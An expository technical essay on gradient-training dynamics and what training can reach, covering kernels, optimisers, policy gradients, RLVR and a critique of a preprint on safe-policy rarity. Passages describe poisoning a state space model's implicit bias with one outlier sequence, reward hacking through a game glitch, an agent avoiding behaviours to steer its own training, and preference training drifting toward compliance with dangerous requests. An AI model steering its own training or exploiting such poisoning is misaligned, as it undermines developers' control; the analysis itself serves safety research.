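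The two-neuron network from the previous section, which returns u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, shows what changes when K is not fixed. If all its weights start at 0.1 and it is trained to return 2 on the input (1, 2), the kernel's entry between (1, 2) and (0, 1) is initially twice its entry between (1, 2) and (1, 0). If K stayed fixed, the flow would end at about 0.40x₁ + 0.80x₂. The actual flow ends at about 0.10x₁ + 0.95x₂, because u₂ grows faster than u₁, which increases the second neuron's part of the kernel and makes u₂ grow faster still. Researchers call this kind of training feature learning, because the hidden neurons come to represent something they did not represent at the start.

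Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel to describe networks whose layers become infinitely wide. But the kernel of a very wide network does not always stay fixed during training. Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019), in *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks*, cite Chizat and Bach's argument that a fixed kernel results from effectively linearising the network around its starting point. Araújo and colleagues study a limit in which each layer averages over its neurons and the weights still move substantially. Each weight then behaves like a particle whose motion depends on the distribution of the others. Their proof covers deep networks, but only with the first and last layers of weights frozen at random values.

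A fixed kernel makes it easy to prove that training avoids a region, because training can never reach a policy outside the slice. But we can conclude little from such a proof about a network whose kernel changes, so anyone who relies on it has to measure K during training to check whether it changes.

### How one training example can change the destination

When the kernel changes, a small difference in the data can send the flow to a different policy. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, prove this for structured state space models, which some language models use as an efficient alternative to transformers. Such a model reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a state of d numbers. At each element, it multiplies the jth number by a weight aⱼ and adds a multiple of the new input. It outputs a weighted sum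 of these numbers. Old inputs persist for a long time if aⱼ is near 1 and are discarded at once if it is near 0.

In this setting, a small "teacher" model labels the training sequences, and a larger "student" model learns from them. The student has more state entries than the sequences have elements, so it can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, some of which fail on longer sequences. Under gradient flow, the velocity of aⱼ is a polynomial in aⱼ. If its constant term is small and all the aⱼ start near zero, they grow slowly until one passes a threshold and pulls ahead. The student then ends with one aⱼ near 1 and the rest near 0, like the teacher, and handles longer sequences too. The constant term depends on the second-to-last element of each training sequence. If that element is large, it can push all the aⱼ up together, and the student spreads the task over many of them.

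The theorem compares two runs from the same starting point. The first uses n sequences whose elements are at most 1 in absolute value. The second adds one more sequence, correctly labelled by the teacher, whose second-to-last element is √n. Both runs reach zero training loss, but only the first generalises to longer sequences. This happens for an open set of starting points, which has positive volume, so a random starting point can fall in it.

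The added sequence is an outlier. Among 100 ordinary sequences, it would contain an element of size 10, which keeps its influence on the average loss from fading as n grows. The theorem also guarantees only a small failure. With eight state entries and sequences of length seven, some coefficient of the student's response is wrong by at least about 0.001, whereas without the added sequence the error can be arbitrarily small. But in experiments reported by Slutzky and colleagues, a few such sequences ruined generalisation altogether. A claim about which regions training reaches in these models therefore has to specify the training data.

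### Parities and the precision of gradients

Some policies are hard to reach because the gradient contains almost no information about them. A parity function returns 1 or −1 depending on whether a chosen subset of the input's bits contains an even or odd number of ones. With n bits, there are 2ⁿ such functions. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can usually identify the right one from little more than n random examples.

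With squared error, the target affects the average gradient for a weight only through its correlation with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so if the derivative has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities of n input bits add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is therefore at most 2^(−n/2), or about 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 bits. Even a correlation this small affects exact gradient flow, but rounding errors easily hide its effect.

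Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent on the whole data distribution fails to learn random parities if each gradient contains even exponentially small noise. The same amount of noise in the labels would do no harm. They also show that SGD on single examples can learn these functions, because it uses details of each example that averaging would remove.

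Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show how what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ. Their model clips each gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is less than 1/8, SGD can emulate any algorithm that learns from examples, and can do so efficiently if the algorithm is efficient. This covers batches of up to 31 examples with 8 bits of precision (ρ = 1/256), and up to 8,191 with 16 bits. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than an algorithm that sees only approximate averages over the data, and no such algorithm can learn random parities efficiently. Full-batch gradient descent can also emulate any algorithm that learns from examples if ρ is less than 1/(8m), where m is the number of training examples.

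The negative result applies to every network of reasonable size trained for a reasonable number of steps. The positive result applies only to networks and starting weights designed for the emulation, trained with a step size of 1 or 2, so it doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn a random parity. But it does refute the claim that no network can learn random parities efficiently from gradients. That claim is true with large batches and coarse arithmetic but false with sufficiently fine arithmetic, so it is incomplete unless it specifies the precision.

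Parities on a few bits are much easier to learn. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so the same counting argument allows typical correlations of up to about 0.0025, well above ordinary rounding error. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that SGD can learn such sparse parities with networks so narrow that no fixed kernel of the same size could represent all of these parities. A claim that training avoids a region, if based on the tangent kernel at the start, would wrongly exclude policies that these networks learn.

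Precision matters for ordinary tasks too. In the two-output example, the gradient for θ₂ is 0.0316 times the remaining error. With 8 bits of precision, this gradient rounds to zero once the error falls below about 3%, so training never gets within 1% of the target, although gradient flow does.

### Momentum

Most optimisers transform the gradient before using it, which changes the speeds that K determines. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, so each step depends mainly on about the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. If β is fixed while the step size shrinks, these gradients span less and less time, and training approaches ordinary gradient flow, run ten times as fast when β = 0.9. This limit still avoids every region that gradient flow avoids.

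If β instead approaches 1 as the steps shrink, the memory can cover a fixed stretch of time. *Move on Muon* (2026) makes this choice for the Muon optimiser and treats it as part of the model, because it changes the limit. For ordinary momentum, suitably scaled, the limit is

dθ/dt = −P,  dP/dt = ∇L − γP

where P is the momentum and γ sets how fast it fades. Now the loss can rise, because the weights can coast uphill. What never rises is the energy L + ‖P‖²/2. A run that starts at rest still cannot cross a barrier higher than its starting loss, but it can leave a shallow basin in which gradient flow would have settled. Two runs can also pass through the same weights with different momentum, so paths in parameter space can cross, and a² − w² no longer stays constant.

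### Adam

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a tiny constant. If it uses the whole training set and its memory is fixed, all the gradients in memory become nearly equal as the steps shrink. Apart from the tiny constant, the limit is then sign flow:

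dθ/dt = −sign(∇L)

Under sign flow, every weight moves at the same speed until the slope of the loss with respect to that weight reaches zero. In the two-output example, the second output gets within 1% of its target at time 31, compared with 4,605 under gradient flow. The loss still never rises, but gradient flow's conservation laws no longer hold. In the two-weight example, sign flow from (2, 0.1) keeps a − w constant and ends at (2.33, 0.43), while gradient flow ends at (2.06, 0.49).

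Sign flow also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes of parameter space, gradient flow follows the same path, but sign flow generally does not. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a small attention model that learns facts such as the capital of France. The model has to use both the subject, France, and the relation, capital. Sign flow learned both at about the same time, or the relation long before the subject, or the subject first, depending on which perpendicular vectors represented the words.

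With minibatches, even sign flow is the wrong limit for Adam. Under SGD, small steps average the noise away, but Adam divides by a quantity that contains the noise, so the noise still affects its average step. Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, derive the limit for fixed memory and batch size, which they call the Adam vector field. At each setting of the weights, the field gives the average step that Adam would take if the weights stayed there. The flow along this field typically comes to rest at points where the gradient of the loss is not zero.

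Adam and SGD can converge to different points on the same problem. Suppose nine of ten data points are 0, one is 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from θ to a data point. SGD with shrinking steps converges to the mean, 0.1. An extreme version of Adam, with no memory, uses only the sign of each example's gradient. It moves down nine times for every move up, so it ends at 0. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on problems of this kind with two data values, Adam with suitably shrinking steps converges to the mean at every batch size only if the two values are equally common.

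But the error is often tiny. For batches of M examples, with M large enough, they bound it by a constant times (1 − β₂)/M, where β₂ controls the memory of squared gradients and is typically 0.95 or 0.999. This bound assumes a bowl-shaped loss and parameters that stay bounded during the run. If the memory instead lengthens as the steps shrink, Adam has a different limit. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) derives this limit as a time-dependent equation whose solutions do approach points where the gradient is zero. At practical step sizes, Adam without momentum also reaches an edge of stability, and *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows* (Damian, 2026) gives a central flow for this regime.

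### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser that developers also use for large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It decomposes the gradient matrix (in practice, its momentum) as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, which measure the gradient's strength in different directions. It then replaces all the nonzero singular values with 1. The small-step limit with fixed memory is spectral flow:

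dW/dt = −UVᵀ

Unlike sign flow, spectral flow follows the same path when the word vectors are rotated. It also learns subjects and relations at more similar speeds than gradient flow does. Li, Di and colleagues show that, when there are more subjects than relations, gradient flow takes longer to learn the subject than the relation, by a factor of about the square root of the ratio of subjects to relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, this factor is 2, while for spectral flow it is close to 1. If a developer stops a gradient-flow run after the model has learned the relation but before it has learned the subject, the model names a capital when asked for one, but often the wrong capital. The analysis covers a single linear attention layer trained from a special symmetric start.

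Spectral flow is not smooth, because a singular value's direction in UVᵀ can change abruptly when the value reaches zero. The usual theorem that exactly one path leaves each point therefore no longer applies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Analysis of Smoothed Matrix-Polar Spectral Gradient Flows for Muon-Type Optimization*, replace each singular value σ with σ/√(σ² + ε) instead of 1. The smoothed flow has a unique solution from every start, and its loss never rises. With momentum, a similar energy falls instead of the loss. As ε shrinks, the smoothed flow approaches spectral flow over any fixed time in which the singular values stay away from zero. But the singular values all go to zero as a run approaches a smooth minimum, so the approximation gives no guarantee about where spectral flow ends.

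### Weight decay, clipping and rounding

For plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ gives gradient flow on the loss plus λ‖θ‖²/2. The flow keeps its general properties for this new loss, but its resting points are no longer those of the original one. AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, shrinks the weights separately from the Adam step. Its full-batch limit is

dθ/dt = −sign(∇L) − λθ

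Once a weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value, the decay is stronger than the sign term and shrinks the weight. A run that starts with all weights between −1/λ and 1/λ therefore stays in that box, whatever the loss. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a matching result for AdamW. If it converges, it reaches a point in the box where no small move within the box lowers the loss to first order. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) explains that the corresponding limit for Muon applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix. These results identify regions that training avoids, which plain gradient flow does not do. But at λ = 0.01 the box allows each weight to range from −100 to 100, so it probably excludes few useful policies.

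Even inside the box, decay can change where the flow ends. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.01, the AdamW flow moves along the valley to exactly (1, 1), while gradient flow with the same decay stops at (0.995, 0.995).

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. As the step size goes to zero, full-batch training with clipping follows the same curve as gradient flow but with a capped speed, so only claims about time change. With minibatches, clipping shifts the resting points because it reduces the influence of unusual examples. If the data are nine zeros and a one, clipping each example's gradient at 0.5 moves the resting point from 0.1 to about 0.056. Clipping each entry of the gradient separately can also change the gradient's direction.

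Rounding the weights themselves can leave no useful limit as the step size shrinks. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, so an update that would raise a weight of 1 by less than 1/256 has no effect. If the format stays fixed, a small enough step size makes every update disappear, and training stays where it started. Developers often avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. They can also round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. The limit is then a random sequence of jumps between representable numbers. Its average velocity at each point matches gradient flow, but individual runs can jump over boundaries that the flow cannot cross.

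## Does the gradient flow of a policy predict what reinforcement learning can reach?

Supervised training uses a fixed training set, but in reinforcement learning the network produces its own data. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. Gradient flow describes this process with exact averages over all possible actions. A real run has only the actions it sampled, so the flow can lead to a policy that the run has almost no chance of finding.

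### The policy gradient

Suppose a policy chooses action a with probability π(a), and the action earns the reward r(a). The average reward is J = Σ π(a)r(a), summed over all actions. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

∇J = Σ r(a)∇π(a) = Σ π(a) · r(a)∇ln π(a)

The second form is an average over the policy's own actions, so we can estimate it by sampling actions from the policy and multiplying each reward by ∇ln π(a). This estimator, called REINFORCE, is correct on average, and most policy-gradient algorithms are refinements of it.

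The exact flow is dθ/dt = ∇J. It is ordinary gradient flow with −J as the loss, so J never falls along it. Most tasks also involve many situations, or states. For a policy that stores a separate number, called a logit, for each action in each state, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write each logit's gradient as a constant times the product of three factors:

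(how often the policy visits the state) × (how often it chooses the action there) × (the action's advantage)

An action's advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state. Even an action with a large advantage contributes almost nothing to the gradient if the policy rarely chooses it or rarely visits the state where it is available.

### A good action that the run never samples

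Take two actions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and a single logit θ. The policy chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is also its average reward. The slope of p is p(1 − p), so the flow is dθ/dt = p(1 − p), and by the chain rule

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Because p never stops rising, the flow approaches the best policy from every starting point. But when p starts at 10⁻⁶, it takes about a million units of time to reach one half.

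Suppose training uses 100 updates, each averaging 1,000 sampled actions, with a step size of 12,000. That step size is far too large for most purposes, but it lets 100 updates cover 1.2 million units of time, enough for the flow to bring p almost to 1. Gradient descent with exact gradients also gets there within 100 steps.

In the sampled run, each B earns zero reward, so it contributes nothing to the update. The run draws 100,000 actions, and the chance that at least one is A is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 10%. In the other 90% of runs, the policy never changes. If A is drawn once, the logit jumps by 12 and p rises to about 0.14, after which the run soon settles on A.

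With a step size of 1, the sampled run would follow the flow well, because a million updates of 1,000 actions each would include many successes, but it would need a billion samples. So the flow reaches A, as does a long enough run with small steps, but nine out of ten runs with the budget above do not.

### What exact gradients guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the exact policy gradient converges to the best policy when every action in every state has its own logit, provided that training starts from every state with some probability. Mei and colleagues added a rate. With a single state, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, the shortfall from the best reward after t steps is at most

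5/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had during the run. If all K actions start equally likely, c is at least 1/K. But in the two-action example c is 10⁻⁶, so the bound promises a shortfall below one half only after 10¹³ steps, although about 2.5 million are enough.

The best action's probability can also fall before it rises. Mei and colleagues consider three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but slowly if the first two are swapped. The second action is then five times as likely as the first and almost as good, so its logit grows faster and it gains most of the probability. After that, the best action's probability grows slowly because it is small and the action's advantage is only about 0.1.

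Such delays can multiply when there are many states. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a construction in which the exact method needs exponentially many steps, or more, to get within even a constant distance of the best reward. A method can therefore converge from every start and still fail to get close in any practical number of steps, as with the sequence of saddles built by Du and colleagues.

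### How sampling can commit a run to a worse action

The natural policy gradient is one of several algorithms that speed up the exact flow. It rescales each update according to how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. In the two-action example, this cancels the factor p(1 − p) and leaves dθ/dt = 1, so p rises from 10⁻⁶ to one half in 13.8 units of time instead of a million.

This speed becomes dangerous when actions are sampled. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies the same two actions with a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and practitioners use it to reduce noise. Chung and colleagues set it to −1, which effectively makes the rewards 2 for A and 1 for B, so sampling B now makes B more likely.

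The exact natural gradient flow converges to A from every starting point, but a run that samples its actions can converge to B, the worse action. Each time the run samples B, the natural gradient update lowers A's logit by at least the step size, so a run that keeps sampling B makes A exponentially rarer. If A starts with probability 0.27 and the step size is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a probability of at least 38% that the run never samples A. The paper's experiment used three step sizes, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each. The share of runs that converged to B was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

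The plain policy gradient is safer because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Each B lowers the logit by the step size times p, so during a long streak of Bs, p falls only as 1/t. If A has probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the chance of missing it for N steps is 1/(N + 1), which goes to zero. If A instead has probability e^(−t), the chance of never sampling it is about 50%.

The variance of the updates does not explain these failures. Chung and colleagues give a three-action problem in which the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a worse action, while a baseline with more variance leads to the best action with probability one. They also show that the algorithm converges to the best action if it samples every action often enough, regardless of its current policy.

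Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extend the result to any number of actions and to a second accelerated method, which divides each gradient by its length:

| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | shortfall falls as 1/t | converges to the best action in probability |
| Natural policy gradient | shortfall falls exponentially | can settle on any action |
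| Normalised policy gradient | shortfall falls exponentially | can settle on any action |

They also prove that an algorithm that learns only from its own samples can converge to the best action with probability one, but no faster than 1/t. Faster convergence carries some chance of failure. Their analysis assumes positive rewards without noise. It matters in practice because the natural gradient is the prototype for PPO, a widely used algorithm, but it does not prove that PPO itself fails in this way.

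Later papers restore some of the guarantees. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy if the baseline is the policy's current average reward. The variance stays unbounded, but the updates become less aggressive. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the plain method with a small constant step size converges with probability one in problems with a single state, even when the rewards are noisy. The noise shrinks by itself as the policy settles, and no action's probability falls faster than 1/t, so the run samples every action infinitely often. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to every constant step size.

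These theorems do not guarantee that the run with 100,000 samples will ever sample A, because an algorithm can sample A infinitely often and still take a million samples to get the first A. Problems with a single state also leave out the difficulty of reaching the right state.

### Success rates and step sizes in language models

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer to a problem, for example in mathematics, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Here an action is a whole response, so the number of possible actions is enormous.

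Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, follow the log-odds of success, ln(J/(1 − J)), where J is the success rate on a problem. They average ∇ln π over correct responses and over wrong ones, and call the difference between the two averages the gradient gap. If μ is the component of this gap along the update direction, a step of length η changes the log-odds by

ημ, with an error of at most Cη²

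where C depends on how large the gradients of ln π are and how quickly they change. A step of length at most μ/(2C) therefore always helps. Above this threshold it may not: Suk and Duan construct a case in which μ is always positive, yet every step lowers the success rate, which goes to zero. The constants in the two results differ widely, so the threshold is sharp only in how it scales.

The safe step is also inversely proportional to the length of the response. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, fits this rule because it divides by response length. But it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes its steps too large when the success rate is close to 100%. At a success rate of 99%, the ratio of GRPO's step to the safe step is about ten times what it is at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training often stalls below 100%.

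They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, in three GRPO runs on different sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with the cumulative sum of ημ roughly as predicted. This supports the account of how success grows, but three successful runs are weak evidence about where collapse begins.

The convergence guarantee needs a starting success rate above zero. Language models satisfy this trivially, because they give every possible response some probability. But if every sampled response is wrong, the accumulated sum does not grow. The two-action example shows how little the speed of the exact flow says about this problem:

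| Algorithm | Exact flow: time from p = 10⁻⁶ to ½ | Chance that 100,000 samples include A |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| REINFORCE divided by the rewards' standard deviation, as in GRPO | 2,000 | 10% |
| Natural gradient, baseline 0 | 13.8 | 10% |

None of these algorithms changes the policy before the first success, so the chance of finding A is the same for all three.

### Can RLVR reach answers that the base model hardly ever gives?

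Researchers disagree about how much this limits language models. Some think RLVR makes a model more reliable at what its base model (the model before this training) could already do, but cannot take it beyond the base model's support, the set of responses the base model can produce. Others think that long enough training on varied problems produces solutions that are new in every practical sense.

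The support contains every response, so the first view, taken literally, rules out nothing. The dispute is about responses likely enough to appear within a realistic number of samples. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a base model fails in 1,000 attempts, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be negligible. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average will fail all 1,000 about 90% of the time. If training raises that model's success rate to 50%, one side can call the result a new ability and the other can call it amplification.

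The gradient flow gives the first view some support. Suppose a problem has two correct responses, with starting probabilities of 30% and 1%, and a wrong one with 69%, and each response has its own logit. Each logit changes at the rate π(a)(r(a) − J), so the common correct response's logit rises faster than the rare one's. When the success rate has risen from 31% to 99%, the rare response has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%, and the chance of seeing it in 100 attempts has dropped from 63% to about 21%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes the speed of this flow but not its path.

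Losing the rare response is harmless on this problem, because both responses are correct. It matters if the common response is a shortcut that works only here and the rare one is a method that would also solve harder problems. Average accuracy would then rise while the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts shrinks.

But this calculation gives every response its own logit, whereas responses in a real network share weights. Suppose a hard problem needs two independent skills, each of which the base model applies correctly once in 1,000 attempts. The model solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so training on this problem alone would probably make no progress. It solves easier problems that need only one of the skills once in 1,000 attempts. If training on those raises the success rate of each skill to 90%, and the skills carry over to the hard problem, the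 model solves it 81% of the time without ever having earned a reward on it.

An experiment by Suk and Duan shows both outcomes on a small scale. They trained a policy with 100 actions and shared weights on situations where its success rate was between 20% and 80%, and tested it on 500 others. Performance rose quickly in some test situations and did not improve in the rest. Performance improved faster where the updates aligned with the gradient gap about as well as they did in the training situations.

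The base model's success rate on a problem therefore limits what RLVR can reach by training on that problem alone. When RLVR trains on a varied set of problems, showing that a response is out of reach also requires knowing how training on the other problems changes that response's probability.

### Does poor exploration keep training away from reward hacking?

Some writers on AI safety use the same mechanism to argue that reinforcement learning need not produce systems that maximise reward. For example, a computer game might have a glitch that pays an enormous reward after exactly 300 precise actions. A policy that gets each action right 90% of the time, independently, completes the sequence with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Training updates the policy using only the actions it took and the rewards it received, so it will almost certainly never reinforce the glitch, however large the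 reward. A policy can also remain stable while missing a high reward, because it never tries the actions that lead to it.

In a stronger version, an agent that understands its own training might avoid trying a behaviour because it foresees that the reward would change what it wants later, much as a person might avoid an addictive drug. By avoiding the behaviour, the agent would keep the gradient towards it near zero.

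Critics reply that an agent able to make this prediction can usually also predict the reward, and may plan how to reach it without first finding it by chance. An agent that searches ahead with a model of its environment can find the 300 actions by calculation. They also expect sufficiently varied training to favour agents that work out how to earn reward in unfamiliar situations, where fixed habits fail.

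The argument shows that training need not find whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The claim that training will avoid a particular behaviour is fragile, because it holds only while the behaviour stays improbable, and improvements in planning or related skills can make the behaviour probable even if it has never been rewarded. The claim is most reliable when nothing in the agent's experience points towards the reward.

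### Preference training can favour an answer outside the data

Because a model's responses depend on shared weights, preference training can also move the model towards a response its developers do not want. This training uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Common methods such as direct preference optimisation lower a loss that depends on the difference between ln π(preferred) and ln π(rejected). Unlike the policy gradient, they can use a fixed set of pairs, without sampling new responses from the model.

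Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request with a curt refusal, a polite refusal or compliance. Developers prefer the polite refusal to the curt one and train on that pair. Assume that training changes a single weight s, which adds 2s to the logit of the curt refusal, s to that of the polite refusal and −s to that of compliance. In effect, s controls how strongly the model refuses. The logit difference between the preferred and the rejected response changes by −s, so gradient flow lowers s for as long as it runs:

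| s | Curt refusal (rejected) | Polite refusal (preferred) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| −1 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| −2 | 2% | 14% | 84% |

The loss falls throughout because the polite refusal keeps becoming more probable relative to the curt one. But the polite refusal's own probability eventually falls, and most of the probability ends up on a response outside the pair. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It happens because the responses share a weight, which links them in the way the tangent kernel describes. If each response had its own logit, the preferred one would always become more probable.

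A real model has many weights that can distinguish the two refusals without affecting compliance, so this example shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common. Gradient flow is useful here as a warning, because one can calculate from the gradients, before training begins, which other responses will become more likely. Reinforcement learning that samples from the model would also begin to produce compliant answers as they became likely, and could penalise them if the reward scored them as bad.

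### Policies that change in stages

Even a run that eventually finds the best policy can spend a long time with a different one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere.

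With 60% of episodes of the second kind, a typical run passed through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Long plateaus separated fairly abrupt changes. A mouse in either of the first two stages never heads for cheese below it or to its right, so the later policies were not refinements of the earlier ones.

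The stages that a run went through depended on the training conditions. Elliott and colleagues did 14 or 15 runs for each of twelve combinations of the share of varied episodes and the discount rate, which determines how much a delay reduces the reward. In some combinations, every run skipped the middle stage. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the network learns to go to the corner and still goes there when the cheese is elsewhere.

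Their explanation comes from a Bayesian model of learning, which spreads probability over all weight settings and updates it as episodes accumulate. After n episodes, the model favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

nG + λ ln n

G is the regret, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible average reward. λ measures complexity by how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent weight settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. When the number of episodes n is small, a simple policy with high regret can be preferred, but as n grows, the regret term dominates. If the simpler of two policies has a λ lower by 98 and a regret higher by 0.1, the preference switches to the other policy at about 8,900 episodes.

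Across 25 runs, estimates of λ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages, so complexity rose as regret fell, which the theory predicts. The estimate drifted down during the last stage although the policy hardly changed, so the weights were still moving among settings that produce similar behaviour.

The theory concerns Bayesian updating, and Elliott and colleagues leave its connection to SGD as an open problem. Plateaus alone cannot confirm the theory, because gradient flow between saddles also produces them. The rise in λ at each transition is more specific evidence. Whatever the cause, a developer who stopped training during the second stage would have a mouse that seeks the corner, and its behavior would look correct in every episode with the cheese in the corner.

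### Which states can a trained policy get to?

A safety claim may be about states of the environment, such as a robot's position and speed, instead of policies. In control theory, a state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, study the states an agent attains under the policies that gradient training produces, which can be a much smaller set than the reachable states.

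"Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces" proves that, over a short time from a fixed starting state, the states an agent reaches concentrate around a surface of at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of action dimensions. For a simulated cheetah with motors at six joints, the limit is 13, however many numbers describe its state. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network with a fixed tangent kernel, very small learning rates, exact knowledge of how actions affect future reward, and an environment without randomness.

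Tiwari and colleagues estimated the dimension of the states that trained agents visited in four simulated robotics tasks, and each estimate was below the bound. They also tested a linear system with one action dimension and 3 to 10 state dimensions. The right sequence of actions can drive this system to any state, but the states reached by randomly drawn networks of the type in the theorem had an estimated dimension of at most 3.

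The attained states therefore occupy a vanishing fraction of the whole space's volume. An agent could still enter a dangerous region, because the theorem bounds only the dimension of the surface, not where it lies. The surface also moves as the policy changes during training. To rule out a particular state, one would have to locate the surface for the policies that training produces and follow it for longer than the short times the theorem covers.

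## Does the rarity of safe models tell us whether training will find one?

The states that a trained agent visits can concentrate on a surface with no volume, so a region's small volume alone doesn't prevent training from reaching it. *The Alignment Trap*, a June 2025 preprint by Jasper Yao, however, argues that safe policies take up no volume in parameter space, so training will never find one.

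### The argument from thin sets

Call a policy perfectly safe if it never produces a harmful output, whatever the input. For a network with n weights, the argument makes three assumptions, which the preprint calls axioms:

- **Thinness.** The settings that give perfectly safe policies form a set of dimension less than n − 1. (The preprint uses Hausdorff dimension, which agrees with ordinary dimension for curves and surfaces but also covers irregular sets.)
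- **Random start.** The starting weights come from a smooth distribution, so they have probability zero of lying in a set of measure zero.
- **Avoidance.** Almost every smooth training path that starts outside the thin set never touches it.

Yao argues that the safe set is thin because perfect safety imposes many constraints at once, which should confine the safe settings to few dimensions. The argument also assumes that training starts at a random point, which is standard. The claim that training avoids a thin set rests on transversality theory, which describes how shapes typically intersect. Together, these premises imply that training has probability zero of ever touching the safe set.

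The codimension of a set is the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the set. A training path is one-dimensional, so it can easily cross a set of codimension 1, but it typically misses a set of higher codimension. "Typically" here means for almost all paths in a family that can shift freely in every direction relative to the set. For example, a sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, and a wire that passes through it still does so after a slight shift of either one. A wire has codimension 2, and if two wires touch, almost any slight shift separates them.

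### Do safe settings have no volume?

*The Alignment Trap* also states a theorem that, for ReLU networks, the robustly safe settings have measure zero. The a·max(0, wx) network from the first section is a counterexample. With positive inputs, it outputs zero on half of the plane of weights, so if zero is a safe output, that half is perfectly safe. A network that always outputs zero is useless, but the theorem doesn't require safe networks to be useful.

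The proof starts from the assumption that the safe set has positive volume. Some safe setting must then have safe settings filling nearly all of every sufficiently small ball around it. The next claim is that a small step from this setting can always bring the safety margin below the required threshold, so every ball around it contains an unsafe setting. This is presented as a contradiction.

The proof has two errors. First, it claims that every ball contains an unsafe setting, but it also describes the margin as a continuous function of the weights, so a network whose margin is strictly above the threshold stays above it under all sufficiently small changes. If harm begins at an output of 1 and the network's highest output is 0.8, no change that moves the outputs by less than 0.2 can make it unsafe. This holds for useful networks too. Second, even if every ball did contain an unsafe setting,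 there would be no contradiction, because "nearly all" allows exceptions.

The preprint's experiment also conflicts with its conclusion. Yao drew 50,000 linear policies at random and found that 186 of them, or 0.372%, had a hazard probability of at most 1%. The preprint presents this as support for the theorem, but a set of measure zero would have contained none of the sampled policies. Testing random policies would turn up an acceptable one about once in 270 draws. These were linear policies rather than ReLU networks, and a 1% hazard is far from perfect safety, but the sample shows that a rare region can still have volume.

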